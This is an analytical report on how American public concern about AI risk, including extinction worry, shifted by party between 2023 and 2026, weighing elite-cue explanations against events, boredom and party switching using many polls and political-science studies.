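Worry might also fade because people get bored with a threat that never arrives. Boredom should lower concern by a similar amount among groups that trust different leaders. It could explain the fall in extinction worry by 2024, but explaining the recovery would also require some new event or warning. Defenders of the cue model can reply that people get bored because leaders stop warning them. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only when worry fades even though leaders keep issuing warnings.

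Another possibility is that people came to see what they would lose if AI development slowed. Concern should then have fallen most among those who gain most from AI. Annenberg's finding about frequent users is consistent with this, but it compares different people at one time and doesn't measure a decline. Voters aged 18 to 34 are the most likely to say that AI has already changed their lives, according to Change Research, but concern among young adults has risen. Defenders of the elite-cue explanation can reply that people learn about these losses from leaders, such as Vance, who said in Paris that regulation could kill the industry. If so, concern should have fallen among people who trust Vance, whether or not they gain from AI themselves.

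### Where the explanations disagree

The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What should happen first | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-following | Leaders change their message | People who heard the message and trust the leader |
| Events and experience | Layoffs, incidents or new uses of AI | People the events affect, whatever their party |
| Leaders follow voters | Public opinion changes | Politicians who face an election soon |
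| Thermostatic response | Government adds or removes rules | People who notice the policy, in both parties, and mainly in their demand for rules |
| Boredom | Months pass without a disaster | Everyone, by about the same amount |
| Awareness of costs | The benefits of AI become visible | People who gain most from AI |

Incidents, warnings and policy changes often come within weeks of each other, so timing alone will rarely show which explanation is right. Party patterns, trust in the messenger and the size of cue effects should be better evidence. If people follow cues, supporters of the two parties should move apart when their leaders do, whereas boredom or a shared experience should move them in the same direction. A warning should also have more effect on people who trust whoever gives it, while a layoff or a power bill can affect people without a trusted messenger. The effect of seeing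 a leader's statement in an experiment also has to be large enough to help explain a nine-point swing in national polls.

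## Whether Republicans and Democrats followed their own leaders

If people take their view of AI from their own party's leaders, Republicans should have become calmer relative to Democrats once the White House began promoting faster development. One subtraction measures this:

Relative change = (R₂ − R₁) − (D₂ − D₁)

R and D are the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who are worried, at an earlier date (1) and a later one (2). Anything that moves both parties equally, such as an alarming incident, cancels out. If people follow their own party's leaders, the result should be clearly negative when Republican leaders are reassuring people and Democratic leaders are not. A result near zero means that worry changed by about the same amount in both parties.

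### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew's national figures stayed flat while the two parties moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. Republican concern fell 14 points relative to Democratic concern (−9 − 5).

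If the parties are equal in size, a nine-point fall among Republicans and a five-point rise among Democrats average out to a two-point fall. That matches the national change from 52% to 50% in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The 2025 survey covered 5,023 adults, so each party's figure could be off by two or three points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the Republican fall, but it might explain much of the Democratic rise.

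The parties had moved together before that. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), in both 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were mainly concerned, so the Republican figure must have been about 46%. Concern therefore rose by roughly 13 to 15 points in each party by 2023, and the parties diverged only afterwards. Zaller's model predicts this sequence when leaders first agree and then divide. However, most politicians said little about AI in 2023, and ChatGPT may have alarmed supporters of both parties at once.

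The figures for 2023 and 2025 can't show whether Republicans became calmer before or after Vance's speech in Paris. They may also have relaxed simply because their party had won the White House. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. The administration was removing AI rules at the time, so these answers probably reflected trust in whoever was governing. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54%, compared with a third of Republicans).

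This explanation works less well for Democrats. Their concern rose 20 points between 2021 and 2025, and 15 of those points came by 2023, while Biden was president. If having their own party in power reassured people, Democrats should have been fairly calm in those years.

### Fear of extinction

The parties did not split in the same way over extinction. The table shows the share of each group who were concerned about extinction in two YouGov polls, one taken on 5–7 March 2025, a month after Vance's speech, and the other from 31 March to 2 April 2026.

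| Group | March 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| Independents | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Republicans | 35% | 48% | +13 |
| Harris voters | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Trump voters | 38% | 47% | +9 |

Republican concern about extinction rose 13 points during a year in which the White House promoted AI acceleration. That is more than chance would usually produce in groups of about 310 people. The rise was 1 point smaller than the Democratic rise, or 3 points smaller when respondents are grouped by 2024 vote instead of party. With samples this small, the difference by party could be off by about 14 points either way, so a moderate cue effect might have gone undetected. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that reassuring leaders made Republicans calmer about extinction that year.

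Supporters of the cue model could reply that Vance never addressed extinction in Paris, so Republicans may have had no cue about it from the White House. They could also reply that Hawley and Bannon were warning their own side. Either reply may be right, but under the second, the model would fit a rise in Republican concern as easily as a fall.

The share of independents who were concerned did not change. Independents tend to follow politics less, so they may have heard fewer warnings from anyone. A rise of up to eight points could also have gone undetected.

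The earlier fall in extinction worry probably also occurred in both parties. In March 2025, between 35% and 38% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike were concerned, compared with 46% of all adults in April 2023. Worry could have held steady in one party only if its supporters had been unusually unworried in 2023, and there is little sign of that. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reported an August 2023 poll of registered voters in which 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Fading warnings or boredom would explain a fall in both parties better than reassurance from one party's leaders.

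In YouGov's figures, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If conservatives stand in for Republicans and liberals for Democrats, Republican concern fell 20 points relative to Democratic concern.

Conservatives' concern probably dipped for a time, even though their trend line is flat. If they moved roughly as Republicans did, their concern fell to the mid-30s by early 2025, recovered by the spring of 2026, and then stopped rising while liberals' concern kept rising. In that case, most of the gap between liberals and conservatives opened after the beginning of April 2026, when Democrats and Republicans were only four points apart.

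That date is uncertain because ideology often divides people more sharply than party does. YouGov also found a wider gap between the parties, of nine points, when it asked early in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race (46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans). Hugging Face was also attacked in July, so the executives' warnings and Trump's reply were not the only new messages after April.

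### The opposing messages of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 four leading AI executives called for slower development, and by 14 September the president had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. These events were the closest so far to a natural experiment on elite cues about AI. If Republicans follow their president, they should have become less worried relative to Democrats in later polls.

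A good comparison needs the same question asked before and after those dates. The closest pair of questions is about the speed of AI development. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September, as Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 22, a change of −17 points for Republicans relative to Democrats, while the national figure barely moved (65% and 64%).

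The Republicans' 12-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of several hundred people, but the Democrats' five-point rise could easily be due to chance.

However, the two polls used different panels and wording. Their nearly identical national totals suggest that these differences did not shift answers overall, but the differences could have affected one party more than the other.

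AP-NORC may also have counted independents who lean Republican as Republicans. In the YouGov poll, 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. If leaners made up a third of AP-NORC's Republicans and answered like those independents, including them would lower the Republican figure only from 66% to about 64%. Most of the drop would remain unexplained.

The bigger weakness is the gap of almost four months between the polls. During that time, election candidates were arguing about data centers. Those arguments probably do not explain the Republican drop, since Republicans were turning against data centers that summer, but other events between June and September might.

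A YouGov poll on 18–21 September, which began four days after Trump's "hoax" post, also showed a wide gap. In it, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Independents were 8 points from Democrats and 16 from Republicans, which hints that Republicans had moved away from everyone else, but a single poll can't show when the gap opened.

Republicans and Democrats were much closer on what to do about AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, and only 18% of Republicans put innovation first. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that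 AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These results may be consistent, because Trump had denied the danger but had not asked his supporters to oppose safety or human control, and he had accepted some guardrails the day before his post. A Republican could accept that the warnings were exaggerated and still want humans to stay in control. The party gap was widest on the seriousness of the risk and the speed of development, where Trump and the executives openly disagreed, and narrow on goals that nobody had attacked.

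The word "safety" is also broad and attractive. It can mean protecting children or privacy, so the 73% does not measure how many Republicans fear a catastrophe.

### Republicans who had not heard or did not follow

Most Republicans seem either to have missed the White House's message that AI innovation came before safety or to have interpreted it differently. Nineteen months after Vance's speech in Paris, *Trump and AI* found that 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% were unsure.

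Some Republicans knew Trump's priority and disagreed with it. If 73% preferred safety and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, at least 15% must have done both (73 + 42 − 100 = 15), and as many as 42% could have.

In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Only 18% disapproved, and 42% were unsure. That uncertainty gives party leaders room to influence opinion, but it also suggests that they had not yet done so very effectively.

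Republican opinion on data centers moved against the White House at least as quickly as Democratic opinion did. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centers nearby rose 15 points among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, and 12 points among Democrats, from 57% to 69%, between the February–March and June–July surveys.

On 19 September Trump called the campaign against AI a hoax by the left that had begun with an attack on data centers. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, checked this against a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters. In the survey, 75% of Democrats opposed building data centers for AI, but so did 47% of Republicans, which is too many for the opposition to be a Democratic invention.

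That summer, majorities in both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the two parties were still 22 points apart. Since the spring, the share saying so had risen by three points among Democrats and five among Republicans, so the parties were not moving apart. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times. Among them, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, with a margin of error just large enough to include no change.

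Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. This was the largest fall of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting. Republicans who came to distrust business could still have been following one of their leaders, even though the administration was championing the industry. Vance had told people to suspect dominant companies that ask for safety rules, and Hawley and Bannon attacked the technology companies more directly.

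In an October 2025 study for Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination, but otherwise the topic seemed nonpartisan. That fits Pew's finding of equal concern in June 2025. It also suggests that eight months after Vance's speech, there was still no clear partisan gap in general concern, as opposed to trust in regulators.

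### Democratic backlash

Democrats may have reacted against Trump on AI, especially if they associate AI companies with him, much as Merkley and Stecula found Republicans reacting against Democratic leaders on climate change. Opinions of AI companies changed at about the right time for this explanation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris Poll, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. By 2026, Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, while Republicans' views had improved. Gallup's finding that Republicans lost trust doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Gallup measured only the change since 2025 and asked about businesses in general.

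But by the spring of 2026, dislike of technology companies had not made fear of extinction partisan. In YouGov's poll that spring, 54% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were very concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, but only 21% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were very concerned about extinction. If hostility to technology companies were driving Democrats' fear of extinction, the 3-point gap on extinction should have been wider.

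Backlash is a more plausible explanation for the months after April. A liberal who distrusts Trump could have taken his denial as a reason to worry more. But the same liberal could have become worried by listening to the executives or reading about the attack on Hugging Face. To tell these reactions apart, polls would have to ask people which statements they had heard and whether they trusted the speaker.

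### People changing party

Party averages can also change when people move between parties, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose 59 of 100 Republicans are mainly concerned about AI. If 18 unconcerned people join them, the share falls to 50% (59 ÷ 118), the same drop Pew found.

The Republican Party grew by about 18% between 2023 and 2026, judging by YouGov's weighting targets. This growth could explain the whole fall only if every newcomer were unconcerned. If 46% of newcomers were mainly concerned, the same share as among Democrats in 2023, the Republican figure would fall only from 59% to 57%. Party switching therefore probably explains a small part of the Republican change, though this estimate is rough because Pew also counts people who lean Republican.

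Researchers can avoid most of the problem by grouping people by a past vote, which can't change. Grouping people this way makes little difference to the rise in extinction worry, which was large among both Harris and Trump voters, but it matters more for expectations about society. Between YouGov's March 2025 poll and its spring 2026 poll, the share of Democrats who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 41% to 51%, while the share of Harris voters rose only from 49% to 50%. Much of the rise among Democrats therefore probably came from people who had not voted for Harris or had only recently begun to call themselves Democrats. Sampling error could also produce a difference this large.

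### Answers that show loyalty

A Republican who privately worries about AI may hesitate to say so to a pollster after the president has called the danger a Democratic hoax. The president's cue would then have changed the person's answer without changing their belief.

Questions that name party leaders seem to produce more partisan answers. In its February–March survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump at regulating AI. Among Democrats, 73% said better, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, the gap was only 24 points on whether the government had regulated AI too little. Yet AI was the least partisan of the eight topics in the report. On immigration, 85% of Democrats thought Harris would have done better and 85% of Republicans thought she would have done worse.

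Loyalty probably widened the September gap between the parties over how serious AI's risks are, but is unlikely to account for all of it. Republicans who wanted to show support for Trump could easily have approved of his AI policy, but most did not. A pollster could estimate the effect of loyalty by naming Trump in the question for only half the sample.

### Use of AI and political values

Differences in AI use can't explain much of the gap in worry between the parties. Frequent users tend to expect less harm from AI, but in Annenberg's summer survey, about a third of both Democrats and Republicans had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month. Use differs more between the ideological extremes. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of people who were very conservative used AI regularly, compared with 18% of those who were very liberal. This may help to explain a gap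 in worry between those two groups.

People might also divide over AI because of values they already hold, such as their views on business and government. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect jobs, prices and the quality of products. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and identified four sets of beliefs.

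People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while more optimistic people favored education and retraining. These beliefs lined up with existing political preferences. Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions to win support. On this account, leaders can appeal to economic fears and hopes that their voters already have. But the survey was about the economy, and people's beliefs about jobs may not predict their beliefs about extinction.

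Values alone also don't easily explain why the two sides changed places. In 2023 conservatives were three points more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity, and by September 2026 they were 17 points less likely. Few people's basic values change that much in three years. Which leaders issued warnings and which dismissed them did change over that period, as did the news about what AI systems had done. That news reached both sides, so it can explain the reversal only if liberals and conservatives interpreted it differently.

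## Whether the public takes cues from AI executives

The heads of AI companies issued the best-known warnings about catastrophe, but they have no party whose supporters back them out of loyalty. Any influence they have must come mainly from their expertise. Listeners have reason to discount what executives say in favor of their own products, so an executive's warning may be more persuasive than a reassurance.

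### Why a seller's warning can persuade

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. The listener starts with some odds that the danger is real and adjusts them by how much likelier the executive's statement would be if it were:

Odds after = odds before × P(statement if the danger is real) ÷ P(statement if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that AI could cause a catastrophe. The listener expects an executive to warn the public 30% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, and to reassure the public the rest of the time. A warning multiplies the odds by 6 (0.30 ÷ 0.05) and raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 60%. A reassurance multiplies the odds by only 0.74 (0.70 ÷ 0.95) and lowers the estimate from 20% to 16%. The reassurance has little effect because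 the listener thought it likely whether or not the danger was real.

A warning loses most of this advantage if the listener thinks it helps the company. The listener might suspect that the warning is marketing, since a product that might end humanity must be very powerful. If the listener thinks executives would warn 25% of the time even without any danger, a warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 20% to 23%.

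Some people also suspect that executives want rules that hurt their competitors, as Vance and Sacks have argued. For example, a safety rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.5% of revenue from a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 50% from one with $100 million.

An executive who asks for regulation weakens the suspicion that the company is warning people only to sell its product, since such a company should resist limits on that product. But the request strengthens the suspicion that the company wants to burden its rivals with rules it can easily afford to follow itself. Neither motive makes the warning false, because a company can profit from saying something true.

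Listeners have more reason to believe a warning when the speaker gives something up to make it. Executives gave up little by signing the extinction statement in 2023, because it committed them to nothing. They would give up far more by slowing their own work, but in September 2026 most of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and governments agreeing to it. The Anthropic researcher who resigned that month gave up his job, and Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone.

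### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

In a Politico poll taken days later, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune. The remaining quarter may include people who suspect the executives are seeking favorable rules. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

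Half the public is a large share to consider the executives sincere, given that most people distrust them. But people can think someone is sincere without thinking they are right, and some people worried without believing the executives. In the same poll, 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, 63% in total. If only about half thought the executives sincere, at least one adult in eight saw a moderate or greater risk without considering them sincere.

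The poll began the day after four executives called for slower development, and there is no earlier poll with the same questions to show how many people already held these views. It therefore can't establish Landymore's conclusion that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying". Trump's "hoax" post appeared on the second day of interviews. Even so, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Harris voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity.

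The public's concerns also differed from the executives' account of the danger. Amodei's essay that month focused on AI agents acting without human instructions. When Quinnipiac University asked people later in September which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents.

### After the 2023 extinction statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after the extinction statement was released, the research group Rethink Priorities showed it to American adults on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take surveys. The group used answers from 2,407 people and a statistical model that adjusted the results to match the adult population by age, education, party and other traits. It estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement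 and 22% opposed it.

These figures measure approval of the statement, not the influence of the people who signed it. Rethink Priorities says it showed respondents the statement but does not mention showing them the signatures. Many people might have agreed that preventing extinction should be a priority no matter who wrote the statement.

A follow-up survey asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed this time, and researchers sorted their explanations into themes, some of which overlapped:

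- 36% thought other problems were more important, often climate change or the nuclear war and pandemics that the statement itself mentions.
- 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 22% thought AI was not a threat yet.
- 9% thought humans would keep AI under control, and another 9% pointed to its benefits.

None of the themes was distrust of the signatories. This suggests that most critics rejected the claim rather than the people who signed it, though people often don't know the real reasons for their opinions, and some critics may not have known who signed.

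Rethink Priorities had also asked about worry in April, which allows a rough comparison from before and after the statement. The share who worried at most "a little bit" in daily life about AI's negative effects was 71% in April and 68% in June. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if worry had not changed.

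Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement both came between the two surveys, so the warnings of those weeks apparently had little immediate effect on everyday worry. They might still have affected beliefs about extinction, which seldom come up in daily life. The surveys can't show whether they did, because the group changed the format of its extinction questions. In the earlier survey, 66% called extinction by AI "not at all likely". In June, when people had to give a percentage chance of it by 2100, only 13% answered zero and the median was 15%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could easily have chosen "not at all likely" from a list, so the difference is not evidence that people suddenly changed their minds.

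YouGov (2023) repeated a question asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who chose robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. This was the only cause that more people chose than before. Nuclear war was still the most common choice at 55%, followed by climate change at 38%.

The extinction statement had been public for only days by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway through the 15 months, and the pause letter and months of news about chatbots had followed. A poll taken in May 2023, before the statement, would have shown how much of the rise came before it. Rethink Priorities found only a small change between April and June, which hints that most of the rise came earlier, though its survey was of Americans and asked a different question.

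Some of the rise in British concern came before ChatGPT. YouGov also asked whether the government should make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI. Support rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, then to 64% in 2023. But Britons were no more likely in 2023 than the year before to expect human extinction in their lifetimes, so their view of what might cause a disaster had changed more than their view of how soon one might come.

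### Statements without names

In a more recent survey, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 American voters five quotations from real elites in random order. They conducted the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws.

| Author of the statement | Main point | Agreed | Disagreed |
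|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | – |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and for a powerful elite | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape and help its companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32% | 31% |

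Toscano and Stone removed the authors' names so that people's feelings about the authors wouldn't affect the results. The survey therefore tested the arguments, not the cues. It can't show whether naming Altman would have led more people to agree with his words because he is an expert, or fewer because he runs OpenAI. To find out, the researchers would have had to name the authors for a random half of the sample.

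Even as a test of arguments, the survey shows little about catastrophe, because none of the five statements warns of one and only Andreessen dismisses fear of AI. He also claims that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created, so some of the 31% may have objected to the praise rather than the reassurance. Altman's more modest optimism did better, with about twice as many people agreeing as disagreeing. Many voters seem willing to accept good news about AI when it concerns science and they aren't being told to stop worrying.

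One respondent wrote in the comments that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves". This person had apparently heard some version of the warnings and taken them as an admission. A single comment doesn't show how common that reaction is, but it illustrates how a warning can persuade someone who dislikes the people who gave it.

### How little people trust AI companies

Trust in technology executives is about as low as trust in politicians. In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of American adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's interest (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). Only 4% had a great deal of confidence, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. In the same survey, 32% had confidence in elected officials, 38% in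 business leaders, 52% in journalists and about 75% in the military.

The question covered technology leaders in general, but people trust AI leaders no more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none. Worrying about AI doesn't require trusting the leaders who warn about it, since 73% in the same poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which means at least 47% of adults were both concerned and distrustful (73 + 74 − 100).

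Elected officials have an advantage that these averages hide, because even a president whom most of the country distrusts has millions of supporters who want to agree with him. Executives have had no comparable group. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that in 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

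By February 2026 the share lacking confidence had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, while the national figure stayed at 59%. Republicans may have become more comfortable with companies that the White House supports. But most of them still lacked confidence, so Republicans as a whole were far from following the White House.

The public has little trust in AI companies, but it trusts some other institutions even less. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) put AI companies at −14 on net trust to use AI responsibly, compared with −18 for large technology companies and −22 for news organizations. Respondents gave positive net scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. An executive's warning may therefore persuade more people when a friend repeats it.

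### Whether reassurance works as well as warning

Warnings from executives probably persuade more people than their reassurances do, but the evidence is indirect. About half the public thinks the warnings are sincere. Pollsters don't seem to have asked the same about reassurances, such as Huang's claim that the risks are overblown. But if only a quarter of people trust AI leaders, most have little reason to accept a reassurance that serves the speaker's interests.

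Popularity may add to the difference. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported that 54% of adults viewed Musk unfavorably and about two-thirds viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably. In 2026 Musk backed a slowdown and Zuckerberg opposed it. But the poll was 19 months old by then, and opinions of Musk also reflected his work for the Trump administration.

People may find a warning credible without becoming much more concerned. Most adults agreed with the extinction statement in June 2023, but everyday worry hardly changed that spring. People may accept a warning and then stop thinking about it.

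A distrusted executive could even raise concern by reassuring people, if listeners think a company is more likely to deny a danger when it is real. Suppose they expect a company to publicly deny a danger 60% of the time when it is real and 30% when it isn't. A denial then doubles their odds that the danger is real, which raises an estimate of 20% to 33%. The effect seems most likely after an incident, when people also first learn of the danger from the denial.

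People who distrust AI leaders outnumber those who trust them by about three to one, so a reassurance from these leaders could raise national concern even if the backlash were weak. If both groups hear the reassurance equally often, national concern rises when the average increase among the distrustful is more than about a third of the average decrease among the trusting (24 ÷ 74 = 0.32).

The polls only partly support this idea. Democrats lost confidence in AI companies and became more worried about extinction, which fits the idea, but they may have lost confidence because they were worried. Republicans' worry rose almost as much by the spring of 2026, even though they had more confidence in AI companies than in 2024. Reassurance that backfired therefore explains at most part of why concern recovered.

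## How far opinion moves when cues are tested directly

Political scientists have two good ways to test whether leaders change public opinion. They can survey the same people before and after a leader takes a new position, or show different messages to randomly chosen groups. Most of this research is about subjects other than AI, but it gives an idea of how much a cue can move opinion, and so of whether cues could explain the nine-point falls in polls about AI.

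### Voters whose parties changed position

Repeated interviews with the same voters help to show whether those who disagree with their candidate on an issue switch candidates, or keep the candidate and change their mind about the issue. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, found that they mostly keep the candidate. In YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, Lenz reported the same tendency in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections, and that people often adopted a candidate's position without knowing whether the candidate was broadly liberal or conservative.

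Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argued that voters learn their party's position during campaigns and adopt it, but this may apply mainly to committed voters. Lenz used panel data to reanalyse four cases that earlier researchers had attributed to priming, in which campaigns make people give an issue more weight when they judge politicians. *Issue Priming Revisited* added people whom Lenz had largely left out, those who did not name a major party as their choice in every interview, and found clear priming across six national elections. Such people matter for AI because the largest group of Americans trusts neither party to handle it.

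The best test of a cue shift comes from Denmark, where two parties reversed their positions while researchers were interviewing their voters. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) surveyed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011. They had guessed that budget deficits would push parties to propose welfare cuts, so they asked about several possible cuts in advance. The governing Liberal Party and its ally, the Danish People's Party, then backed cutting the maximum period of unemployment benefits from four years to two. Some months later, the Liberal prime minister proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

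On a scale from 0 to 1, support for shorter benefits among the two parties' voters rose from 0.57 to 0.71, according to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Liberal voters' support for ending early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87. Support among other parties' voters did not change. Slothuus and Bisgaard put the effect at about 15 points on each issue, and say that many of the people whose support rose had previously opposed the cuts.

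Panel data of this kind are well suited to testing a claim about cue shifts because researchers know what each person thought beforehand, so they can't mistake people switching parties for people changing their minds. Voters for the other parties saw the same economic news, but their opinions held steady, which suggests that the news did not cause the shift. On one of the issues, less than two months separated the interviews before and after the reversal, which left little time for anything else to change people's opinions.

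The Danish parties also gave reasons for the cuts, so the 15 points combine the effects of the cue and the arguments. Slothuus thinks the voters were learning from their parties rather than following them blindly.

A similar study in Finland found a smaller effect. In December 2020, a center-left government decided to end a benefit that supported unemployed older workers until retirement age. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, 2025) compared about 1,000 people's answers from three months before the decision and two months after it. Support for ending the benefit rose by 13.3% of the scale among government voters and by 4.3% among opposition voters, so government voters moved about 9 points further. Workers aged 55 to 63, who stood to lose the benefit, moved about as much as everyone else.

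The Finnish researchers interviewed people only twice, so they could not check whether the two groups had already been drifting apart. They also changed the question in the second survey, telling people that parliament had approved the reform. Some people may accept a law once it has passed, which might explain why opposition voters moved too.

Between 2013 and 2016, 30.5% of National Party voters and 27.5% of Labour voters in New Zealand moved closer to their leader's position on a proposal to change the national flag, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*. These figures count only movement toward the leader, so they overstate the net effect if other voters moved away.

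All of these studies measured opinions about what the government should do, which people may be happy to leave to their party, whereas whether AI could end humanity is a question of fact. Slothuus and Bisgaard argue, based on their other research, that parties also shape how their supporters interpret facts, but the 15-point effect was on policy opinions.

### Experiments with leaders' statements

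Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, which made an experiment possible. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy, told others that he supported the conservative alternative, and asked a third group for their opinions without mentioning him. The survey covered 1,300 Americans and issues such as the minimum wage, guns and climate change, according to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*.

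Many people moved toward whichever position they heard was Trump's. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives, and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so. Because everyone in a survey gets the message, the result for people who knew little supports Zaller's claim about acceptance. The Canadian election study did not support that claim.

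Facts can weaken the effect of a cue. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) reports two experiments in which people who received information about a policy relied on that information at least as much as on their party's position. LSE (2019) describes an experiment in which Democrats favored whichever tax their party backed, sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes fall hardest on the poor.

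Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested information and effort separately in two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. They also write that the influence of cues varies dramatically from one context to another. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* adds that some people may read policy details mainly for hints about what their own side thinks.

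In other experiments, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that arguments persuaded partisans about as well even when they also learned that their party's leader disagreed. If this holds for AI, Amodei's case for slower development could persuade a Republican who knows that Trump called the danger a hoax. Trump's cue would also have an effect, but it would not automatically cancel the argument's.

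Several conditions affect how strongly a cue works, and they do not all point the same way for AI:

- Importance: *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* found that party cues move people less on issues they consider important. Few voters rank AI near the top, so their views should be fairly easy to move.
- Party conflict: Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that when parties are polarized, people rely more on endorsements and less on evidence, and become more confident in the result. Cues about AI catastrophe may therefore have grown stronger after Trump blamed Democrats for the fear.
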